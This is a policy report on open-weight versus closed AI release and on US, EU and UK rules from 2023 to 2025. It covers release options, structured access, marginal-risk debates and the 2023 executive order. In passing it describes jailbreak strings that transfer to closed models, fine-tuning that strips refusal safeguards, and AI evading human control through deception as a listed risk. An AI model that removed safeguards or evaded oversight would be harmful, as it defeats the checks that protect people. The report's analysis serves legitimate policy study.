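# Open weights and controlled access in US, EU and UK AI policy, 2023–2025

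## Ways to release an AI model, from closed interface to published weights

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers that determine its outputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through an interface, or not at all. Between 2023 and 2025, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom each had to decide whether developers of the most powerful models should stay free to choose between the two. President Biden requested advice on the question in an executive order of October 2023. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, responded in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. A US export rule of January 2025 then covered the weights of some closed models, the EU's AI Act set special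 terms for open-source models, and the UK relied on voluntary commitments by companies.

How sensible any of these measures looks depends on what people can do with a model's weights that they can't do through a chat window, and on what the developer can still do about it.

### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long calculation, and the weights are the numbers used in that calculation. GLM-5.3, a 2026 model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 753 billion weights, according to its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The developer sets the weights by running a program that processes a very large number of examples and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. Lawmakers use it to set thresholds, such as 10^25 and 10^26 operations in the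 European and American rules, because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested what the model can do.

Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, costs far less. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own documents, or a university might fine-tune one for a minority language. The cheapest methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones.

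Further training can also substantially change what a model can do. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, but its score on ExploitBench, a test of developing attacks on real software flaws, rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber skills had grown faster than the company expected. Few outsiders could probably match the effort Z.ai put into the training.

Safeguards are measures that make a model, or the interface to it, refuse or block harmful uses. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, and that training is stored in the weights. They also filter inputs and outputs and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. They can do this on their own servers because users reach a hosted model through the developer's chat page or API (application programming interface, which other software uses to send inputs to the model and receive its outputs). Someone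 who downloads the weights gets the refusal training but not the developer's filters or monitoring.

### Seven release options

Developers have several options between keeping a model secret and releasing everything. The table orders seven of them by how much the user gets.

| Release option | What the user can do | What the developer can still monitor, change or revoke |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly; outsiders may see an announcement, or a product with the model inside | Everything |
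| Hosted access for vetted users | Approved people or firms send inputs and receive outputs, for approved purposes | Sees who asks for what; can alter the model or its filters and close an account |
| Public API | Anyone who signs up can query the model and build applications on it | The same powers, with less knowledge of who the users are |
| API with fine-tuning | Users can also train their own variant on the developer's servers, without receiving the weights | The same powers; can also screen the training data and withdraw the variant |
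| Weights for vetted researchers | Selected people run, study and modify the model on their own machines | Picks the recipients and can bind them by contract; cannot watch them or recall copies |
| Public weights under a restrictive licence | Anyone can download, run and modify the model, though the licence rules out some uses or users | Can sue over a breach it hears about; can offer new versions, which users may ignore |
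| Fully open source | Anyone can use, change and pass on the model for any purpose, and can retrain it from the published code and data | Can offer new versions, which users may ignore |

OpenAI first offered GPT-3, its 2020 language model, only to approved users. Vetting has since returned for the models that are best at hacking. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using them, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An API also gives the developer less control than it seems to if users can fine-tune the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, warns that fine-tuning through an API can override a hosted model's safeguards, even though the user has no access to the weights.

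A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, but it is open-source only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. People often call both kinds "open source". Meta's Llama models are open-weight, but most experts do not count them as open-source because their licence has restrictive conditions. GLM-5.3 has a milder set of restrictions. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a licence that permits local use, fine-tuning and commercial use, but requires companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue to undergo a security review before they offer the model to others as a service. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions. Stricter definitions of open source also require the training code and data, so the MIT licence alone would not make GLM-5.3 Flash open-source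 under them. The term also matters in law because the EU AI Act ties its open-source exemption to conditions on the licence.

### Solaiman's gradient and the one-way step

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) did much to shape the idea that openness is a scale. Irene Solaiman, of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, sorted the ways developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases make outside audits and research easier but make risks harder to control.

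Whether an AI system is open depends on which parts are available and to whom. At several of the levels of release, access can be public or limited to approved users, so developers decide who gets access separately from what they get. A system also includes more than the model. Material such as evaluation results and data documentation helps outsiders judge its risks, while material such as training code helps them rebuild it. A developer can document a model thoroughly while keeping its weights private, or publish the weights and say little about how they were produced.

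A developer can switch a model from an API to downloadable weights at any time but cannot reverse that step, a difference that the word "gradient" obscures. Tse and colleagues treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Sending the weights only to vetted researchers does not fully avoid this problem. Solaiman points out that researchers share files with colleagues, so restricting downloads creates a barrier but does not give the developer reliable control.

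The usual response is staged release, in which the developer widens access step by step and leaves time between steps for problems to surface. Solaiman's list includes it as a level of access, although it is really a way of moving through the other levels. OpenAI used staged release for GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model, smallest first, over nine months while it and outside partners studied possible harms. Stability AI planned a similar release for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and began with a hosted version, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

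GLM-5.3 is a recent example. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced in August 2026 that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and would let only selected security partners use it in the meantime. A Concordia AI researcher told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai released the weights at the end of the month.

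Tse and colleagues cite this as an example of staged release, but Z.ai co-wrote their framework and is hardly a neutral judge of its own launch. Two weeks is also short, given that Solaiman estimated that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. The delay gave defenders a head start and Z.ai a last chance to change its mind, but Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model afterwards.

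### What changes when anyone can download the weights

NTIA lists three consequences of publishing weights, and they recur in almost every later argument.

People can customise the model in ways the developer never planned, by fine-tuning it, merging it with other models, or compressing it (storing each weight less precisely) so that it fits on smaller machines. The GLM-5.3 page on Hugging Face lists three fine-tuned versions, 37 compressed ones and about 410,000 downloads in one month. The same techniques also remove safeguards. Most users have neither the skill nor the wish to do that, but Tse and colleagues note that one professional team can strip out the refusals and post the result for everyone else. Users also get around the safeguards of closed models with "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, but in that case the developer can see the jailbreak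 spreading and patch it.

A developer that publishes a model's weights also loses control of the model and can no longer monitor its use. It cannot suspend abusive users or make people running old copies install a fix. Hosting sites can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report* considers this a significant barrier for casual misusers. Removal does little to stop determined misusers, because copies remain elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point from which anyone could remove it. A developer can also hardly enforce a licence's ban on uses it never learns about.

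Finally, users can run the model on computers they control. Nobody else can switch it off, and a hospital can process patient records without sending them to a third party, but malicious users get the same privacy. Hugging Face found another advantage in 2026 while investigating a security breach involving OpenAI's models. Axios reported that it used GLM-5.2 because the safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help.

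How privately someone can run an open-weight model depends on its size. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model being available and being accessible. It estimates that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000 before servers and electricity. At the original precision, it takes eleven chips, costing about $300,000. People can rent the chips instead, but then the model runs on a cloud company's hardware, and NTIA observes that legal tools such as takedown requests are more likely to work when a model needs a commercial data centre. By contrast, a small model that imitates a larger one may run on a personal computer. A closed model with a simple chat page can easily be more accessible than a very large open-weight model, including to criminals with few technical skills.

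### Shevlane's structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the best-known case for keeping models behind an interface. Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, argues that developers should offer controlled, arm's-length use of their systems, and that this requires two kinds of control.

Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Some are built into the software and others into the procedure for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model making medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, which is a clumsy software control. Or it could vet customers and turn away those who want a diagnosis tool.

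Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls, which they could otherwise remove by retraining the model. The most obvious step is to keep the weights and training code private. A developer may also cap the number of queries, because a user who collects enough outputs can train an imitation on them.

A file of model weights is both information and a tool. People can inspect it, copy it and send it on, and with the right computer they can use it to write essays or sort posts. Publishing the file gives people both the information and the tool, while an API gives them only the tool. Shevlane compares API access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Laboratories that print DNA to order already work similarly. They screen each order for dangerous sequences and give the customer the DNA but not the printing machine.

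Shevlane argues that a developer can't publish a model file and leave out only the dangerous part, because selective disclosure works for facts but not for know-how. A government can disclose one fact about its arsenal and keep another secret. Know-how has many applications, good and bad, and no partial amount of it enables only the good ones, because the user knows either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything.

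Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers built in 2019. They worried about its offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text from it. Users who found substitute code online could still run the full model, offensive outputs included. Shevlane accepts that people willing to go to that trouble might be more responsible on average, but considers this a very rough filter. He says much the same of GPT-2, and does not count its staged release as structured access because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at writing fake news, and nothing stopped users from modifying them. He adds that developers cannot take back disclosed information if they turn out to have misjudged the risk, and that recipients can pass it on to people the developers would never have approved.

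Structured access could also work on a user's own machine. Shevlane describes methods that encrypt the weights, or that add extra weights which ruin the model's performance if anyone changes them. But he expects local control to be difficult and sees more promise in hosted models. With GPT-3, OpenAI sorted uses into permitted, forbidden and case-by-case, and could see whether customers followed the rules. It was wary of open-ended chatbots but would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. A customer could build one by placing each question in a template of examples, including one in which the model declined a question about politics, and OpenAI could check the template. NTIA later used "structured access" more loosely, for layers of access that might include giving vetted researchers the weights themselves.

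Controlled access makes work harder for people who need to examine a model's internals. Shevlane suggests that a researcher could send an analysis program to the developer, who would run it on the weights and return the results, or that trusted researchers could get deeper access on condition of confidentiality. He does not settle how much they could learn before they knew enough to rebuild the model. This kind of access has been slow to develop. In 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed research on a model's internals among the benefits of open weights, because APIs alone do not provide the access that some of it needs.

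### The charge that structured access centralises power

Structured access lets developers decide who may use a powerful technology and for what, so it seems likely to concentrate power in a few companies with commercial interests. Solaiman gives this concern a lot of weight, adding that these companies cluster in Western countries while their choices affect people everywhere. Shevlane has three replies.

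Developers need not make the final decision about who can access their models. Governments could regulate access decisions, much as they forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, or require developers to give outside researchers access. Independent bodies could instead set the standards, or run a shared platform that hosts many developers' models and decide who gets access to what.

Drawing on the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, he also says that publishing a model gives each user the freedom to use it as they like but no power over how anyone else uses it. If democratising AI means that people jointly decide how society uses it, publication makes that harder, because it leaves no point at which a joint decision could take effect.

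The third reply is that wide availability may favour the already powerful. Making handcuffs easy to buy does not spread the power of arrest, because only the police have legal authority to use them. Similarly, employees cannot use their company's surveillance software to monitor their boss. By contrast, a developer that controls access could refuse to let a government use its model for repression.

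The handcuffs argument is fair for surveillance tools but less convincing for a general-purpose model, which a small firm or a university in a poor country can use without anyone's authority. The regulatory reply depends on institutions that did not exist when Shevlane wrote. Until they do, the company sets the rules. OpenAI had been wary of open-ended chatbots built on GPT-3, but it launched its own chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022.

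In Hohfeld's scheme, an immunity is protection against someone else's power to change your position. People who hold a copy of the weights have this protection because the developer cannot raise their price, alter their copy of the model or cut them off. Many defenders of open weights care about this immunity, which an interface run by someone else cannot provide.

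## Five arguments about the risk of releasing weights

By early 2024, officials in Washington, Brussels and London faced five main arguments about whether developers should be free to publish the weights of powerful models. Much of the disagreement arose because some arguments concerned existing models and others concerned models not yet built.

### Developers can't take weights back

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models would soon be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They call any model with public weights "open-source". Their argument depends on three premises: future models may give serious help to people who want to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, anyone who holds the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model once the harm becomes clear.

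The second premise was easy to support in 2023. Users could switch off the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Misuse is also far cheaper than development. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but at most six cents to run on a 750-word prompt. Publishing one model can also weaken the safeguards of others. Researchers used the weights of two open-weight models to find strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

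One objection is that publishing source code tends to make software safer, because many people look for flaws and fix them. Seger and colleagues respond with an earlier analysis by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, in which whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends on what each side would have known anyway, how well each can use the information, how many people work on fixes, how good the fixes are, and how easily they spread. A software patch usually solves the problem, and computers install it automatically. With AI models, by contrast, researchers often can't locate the source of a fault, and their fixes tend to be partial. Some users will also refuse a safety update because it removes something the old version could do. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative because the balance will differ between models and uses.

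In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) had made a related case to regulators that July. They add that a developer may not know what it is publishing, because users keep discovering new abilities in a model long after its release. They suggest that developers treat potentially dangerous models similarly to newly found software flaws, which security researchers keep secret until the company responsible has had time to fix them.

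They also admit that capabilities can spread without anyone deciding to publish them. When Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first LLaMA model in early 2023, users posted them online within a week. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on outputs from an OpenAI model to imitate ChatGPT. So keeping weights closed probably delays the spread of capabilities, and the length of the delay depends on the developer's security and its competitors' speed.

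Both papers recommend that developers assess the risks before release. Seger and colleagues say this should include testing what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. They say that if the risks outweigh the benefits, the developer should use staged release or structured access instead, and that governments should be able to enforce this, possibly through licences. Anderljung and colleagues would add no restrictions to a model with no severe risks, monitor an uncertain case for perhaps 12 months, and keep a model off the market if its severe risks can't be reduced enough.

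Neither paper recommended that governments close the models of 2023. Seger and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not claim any existing model is too risky to publish, and they expect some closed models could become safe to publish as society's defences improve.

### Only the added risk should count

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, ask about marginal risk, meaning how much open-weight models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. For example, a model that explains how a dangerous virus spreads may add little risk if the same explanation is on Wikipedia. They adapted their six-step framework from the way computer security specialists analyse threats, and worked through two examples.

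| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the attacker | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open-weight models | Attackers already have automated tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools already exist; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
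| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders use layered security, run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open-weight model | Vast numbers of images and real victims; fine-tuned models make it easy for non-experts |
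| 5. Ask how easily society can defend against the added risk | Defenders can use AI models too | Some models run on a phone, so nobody can contain them; platforms can act against specialised models and the images |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | Safeguards on future models won't affect those already released |
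| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also scored seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse, and found six incomplete. A study of biological weapons did not compare the model's help with what people could find on the internet. A study of disinformation showed that AI makes text cheaper to write but left out the cost of distributing it, which is probably larger. Only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered all six steps. It found that photorealistic material of this kind made up less than 1% of what people shared on the forums it examined, and that most of it came from Stable Diffusion models.

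The paper by Seger and colleagues was one of the six, and Kapoor and colleagues scored only its discussion of cyberattacks. They found no account of how common malware attacks already were, no evidence that open-weight models had contributed to any, and no comparison with jailbroken closed models. They stress that an incomplete study may still be right, although it can't show an increase in risk on its own. Their low risk rating for finding software flaws doesn't refute Seger and colleagues either, because the discussion of cyberattacks in the earlier paper is mainly about creating malware, which Kapoor and colleagues say needs a separate analysis.

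They recommend that governments fund research on marginal risk and consider intervening only if that risk proves significant. Even then, the best response may be to strengthen the likely targets. They warn against rules that make developers responsible for everything that others do with a model, because a developer that has published the weights can't comply. NTIA later based its report on its own version of the marginal-risk test.

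The test can miss a gradual rise in risk if governments apply it to one release at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small increases in marginal risk can add up. If each of ten successive models made some attack 10% easier than the model before it, each increase would look minor, but the attack would end up about 2.6 times as easy. A government could detect the total increase by comparing new models with a fixed starting point as well as with the latest competitor.

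Tse and colleagues argue that a comparison on release day does not settle how much harm a model could do later, since people may fine-tune it further. They cite DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model from January 2025, whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical for anyone who got past its safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That claim is a little too strong, because the absence is some evidence about the models people have already used, though weak evidence about much more capable ones.

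Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover risks that nobody has thought of, and that they leave out scenarios in which an AI system itself takes control. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, include AI systems evading human control among the dangers they want regulators to prepare for.

Some authors on both sides worked for companies with a stake in the debate. *Frontier AI Regulation* had authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which sell access to closed models. The marginal-risk paper had authors from Meta, which publishes open-weight models, and Hugging Face, which hosts them.

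### Who gains power if weights stay closed

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in October 2023, around the time of Biden's executive order and the UK's AI Safety Summit. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, the journalist Maria Ressa and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan.

The signatories accept that people can abuse open models but say the same of proprietary technology, and they say that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that only tight proprietary control can prevent large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They also warn that hasty regulation can concentrate power and so damage competition and innovation. They don't demand that developers publish everything, and they acknowledge that they disagree about how to manage and release open models. In March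 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, urged the White House and Congress to exercise "great caution" in regulating the publication of models.

The joint statement is short and doesn't fully support its claims. Kapoor and colleagues explain the mechanism better. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model may do, and if thousands of products use the same model, they may all fail in the same way. Scientists need a model to remain available to repeat an experiment, but companies regularly retire closed models. Some research also requires a model without safety filters. For example, one study simulated how people behave online, including their toxic posts.

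The same authors doubt that open weights would do much to reduce concentration further up the supply chain. Training the Llama 2 family would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices for rented chips, already more than most organisations could afford, and publishing weights does not loosen a few companies' hold on the chip market.

Seger and colleagues accept that concentrated power is a problem but think open weights are a limited remedy. They distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: letting more people develop it, use it, profit from it, or govern it. Publishing weights helps most with development and least with governance, because it gives the wider public no say in what AI companies do. It can even strengthen the company that publishes them, because outsiders improve its model for free, and the company can absorb their improvements and hire people who already know its tools.

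They would rather have governments regulate the companies, and have citizens' assemblies or publicly chosen boards make important decisions. This has the same weakness as Shevlane's similar reply. In 2023 public involvement consisted largely of consultations run by Meta and a new grant programme at OpenAI, whereas anyone who downloads a model gains some independence immediately. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has also complained that the usual case for closed models leaves out the risk of centralised control. The institute found it telling that a report on competition risks in AI came from the UK's competition regulator and not from an AI policy institute.

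### Arming rivals or spreading one's own technology

The geopolitical argument has two versions, which lead to opposite policies. The first is that publishing weights gives rival states a capability they would otherwise have to develop or steal. Anderljung and colleagues name "adversary governments" alongside criminals as actors that regulators can't reach. This version supports export controls on weights and better protection against theft.

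The second argument is that a country gains influence when the rest of the world builds on its models, so its government should encourage developers to publish them. The fullest statements of this view came after 2024, mostly from companies with money at stake. *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, from the large venture capital firm a16z, argues that whoever supplies the infrastructure can shape the technology's direction and the norms that come with it. Microsoft's open letter from July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Seger and colleagues had already explained why the comparison fails for security fixes, but it holds up better for the letter's main point, that shared tools gave American engineers and companies a common base to build on.

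Which version is more convincing depends on who is ahead. At one point in the early 2020s, models from US industry made up well over half of all open-weight downloads, according to Tech Policy Press' *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power*. That share has since fallen, and China's has grown since early 2025. a16z reports that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed 700 million downloads on Hugging Face by January 2026. Downloads are a rough measure of influence, since one automated system can fetch the same file many times, but the shift toward Chinese models is clear.

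Withholding the weights of American models does little to slow China if Chinese developers publish equally good models, and it leaves foreign users to build on the Chinese ones. Withholding can still slow China when closed models are ahead of anything public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put that lead at less than a year. A government could therefore guard the best models and encourage developers to publish the next best.

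### Stopping harm where it happens

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, who helped write the marginal-risk paper, went further in March 2024. In *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they argue that safety depends mostly on where and how people use a model, so neither developers nor regulators can determine it by examining the model alone.

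Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone a link to a malicious page. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the page, which the criminal doesn't need to show the model. A developer could therefore stop its model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails. Similarly, most questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary biology questions, and a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

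Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be tools at the points of attack, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. If they are right, it may not matter very much whether a model is open or closed. They want outside experts to test models for early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, and anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse.

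They allow a few exceptions, including child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever the user's purpose. They originally listed sexual images of real people made without consent as another exception, but corrected the essay after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether someone has consented. They still think refusing all nude images is a reasonable tradeoff.

A more important concession is that the developer of a closed model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account and spot a pattern, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. The risk of losing the account or facing prosecution may also deter misuse. A developer loses the ability to monitor requests this way when it publishes the weights, so by the essay's own reasoning, closed models have an advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that developers had published too little for anyone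 to know how well such monitoring worked.

Cullen O'Keefe, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, answered with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agrees with many of their points but argues that it makes sense to aim some interventions at the model and others at its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Safety engineers have traditionally started from use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) points out that they would assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather, while work on frontier AI usually looks at the model apart from any application.

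Downstream defences work best when an attack has to pass a checkpoint that someone else controls, as an email does. They are much weaker when the attacker can do everything on a private computer and share the results over encrypted channels, as with fake sexual images. They also shift the burden onto everyone else, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, because people have to be more careful about believing photographs now that anyone can fake a realistic one.

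### Where the arguments really conflict

The arguments from irreversibility and marginal risk are more compatible than the public debate suggested. Anderljung and colleagues had already written that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk beyond what it would be without the model, which is essentially the marginal-risk test. Someone could accept both papers and conclude that Meta was right to release Llama 2's weights and that the weights of a much more capable successor should be withheld.

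The low rating for finding software flaws depends heavily on its date. The 2024 analysis assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders, and that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3 to try to secure that advantage for defenders.

The two sides disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues think it is prudent to assume that the next generation of models could be capable of extreme harm, and want developers to assess the risk before they publish. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to justify any rule that would heavily burden open developers. Caution makes sense where there is a plausible route to mass casualties, because developers can release withheld weights later but cannot recall published ones. But if developers applied the same reasoning to every conceivable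 misuse, it would justify withholding almost anything. Mozilla's signatories would add that a market dominated by a few firms is also hard to undo.

Better evidence can't fully settle the argument about power. Two people could agree on the probability of a disaster and still disagree about how much risk is worth accepting to keep a few companies from deciding what everyone else may do with AI.

Since 2024 some of the main authors on opposing sides have worked together, without obviously changing their positions. Seger joined the British think tank Demos, which worked with Mozilla on a report about balancing openness and risk after a workshop in June 2024, according to OpenMined's *Open Horizons*. Seger later co-wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) with Rishi Bommasani, Kevin Klyman, Shayne Longpre and Peter Henderson,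 who had all co-written the marginal-risk paper.

Casper and colleagues accept that open weights support research and distribute power, but also that people can modify them arbitrarily and share them irreversibly. They set out 16 research problems, including how to keep dangerous material out of the training data and how to make safeguards harder to remove. They expect that enough fine-tuning will defeat any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make harmful changes require a lot of resources. They deliberately leave out governance questions, including when a government should stop a developer from publishing.

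## The 2023 US executive order: reporting duties and an open question about weights

Before imposing any duties on AI developers, the US government obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on July 21, 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments, the third of which was to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights" from hackers and disloyal staff. The companies promised to limit access to employees whose jobs required it, to watch for insider threats, and to store the weights securely enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

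This wording treats weights as a trade secret. A company could publish its own model without breaking the promise, because it would have authorized the release. A fact sheet issued with the commitments went slightly further, stating that the companies agreed weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called this line a "gaping hole" in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Meta had released Llama 2 that week, and an uncensored version of one of the models appeared online within a day.

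The vagueness probably reflects disagreement among the companies. Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that Meta had published some of its most advanced models, that most of the other signatories were reluctant to do the same, and that the companies reached no consensus on how to decide whether to release a model. The companies also left open how safety test results would affect that decision.

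Most of the commitments would not have applied to Llama 2 anyway, because those that mention particular models covered only models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Eight more companies signed up in September, under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). This text kept the wording on weights but covered models more powerful overall than the most advanced one each company had produced itself. A company well behind OpenAI therefore had to test and protect its next flagship model even if GPT-4 was already better.

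### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed a much broader document, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Most of its roughly 20,000 words concern other matters, such as civil rights, immigration and the government's own use of AI. The parts that matter for open weights depend on a new legal term, "dual-use foundation model", which section 3(k) defines by five conditions:

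- The developer trained the model on broad data.
- The model generally uses self-supervision, which means learning to predict parts of the data without people labelling the examples.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters (for practical purposes, weights).
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or it "could be easily modified" to do so.

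The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Scharre called all three somewhat speculative in CNAS's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), although the best models already showed early signs of them. Z.ai's reasons for delaying GLM-5.3 show that the cyber example is no longer speculative.

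Under the last sentence of Section 3(k), a model meets the definition even if the developer has added technical measures to stop users from exploiting its dangerous capabilities. Together with the words "could be easily modified", this means officials should consider what the model could do for someone who had removed its safeguards and trained it a little further. Scharre explained that the drafters included modification because companies' refusal training was so easy to undo.

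This test is partly hypothetical for a closed model, but for an open-weight model it describes what anyone with the weights and some skill can do. A developer that planned to publish its weights therefore couldn't avoid the definition by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. The definition was arguably a bit hard on closed models, because it made no allowance for developers with excellent monitoring. But it led only to reporting duties, so the burden on closed developers was small.

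The order does not define "easily", so it is unclear whether GLM-5.2 would have counted as easily modified. Z.ai trained the same base model into the much more capable GLM-5.3, but probably few outsiders could have done so. The minimum size is a separate problem, because a small model trained to imitate a larger one might have dangerous abilities but too few parameters to qualify.

### What companies had to report

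Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. The reports covered three subjects, and the information the government received would have depended on what the developer planned to do with the weights.

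| What the company had to report | If it keeps the weights | If it plans to publish them |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training, and how it secures the process | Advance notice of a powerful model | The same notice, but no explicit duty to disclose the release plan |
| Who owns and holds the weights, and how it protects them | Whether thieves could get the model | Whether thieves could get it before release; nothing useful afterwards |
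| Results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or faulty behaviour, and what it did in response | What the model can do and how well the safeguards work | What the model can do; little about safeguards unless the testers tried to remove them |

The duty to report how a company protected its weights did not require any particular security measures. It made limited sense for a company about to publish its weights, which could truthfully answer that it would protect them only until release. That answer would still have had some value, because a theft before release takes away the developer's chance to finish testing or change its mind. After publication, nobody could list everyone who possessed the weights, and downloading them did not by itself make someone a developer with a duty to report.

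The testing duty was also weaker than it looks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another part of the Commerce Department, was supposed to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication, but they did not have to run such tests. The list also omitted the test that matters most for open weights, which is of what the model can do after someone fine-tunes it for harm. Seger and colleagues had recommended that test a month earlier.

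Scharre observed that the order did not address what would happen if officials found a company's safety measures inadequate, and that companies did not need approval before deployment. A developer could have reported alarming results to Commerce and published the weights the next day without breaking the reporting requirements.

In *What the executive order means for openness in AI*, Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, who defend open weights, judged the order good news on balance because it did not require licences or make developers liable for what others do with their models. But they objected that it required no public transparency about training data, use or effects, since the reports went only to the government.

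They also liked the order's emphasis on protecting the targets of attacks. For example, the order directed agencies that fund life-science research to make grant recipients buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. It therefore adopted part of the argument for stopping harm where it happens, as well as the argument for examining models before release.

### The thresholds

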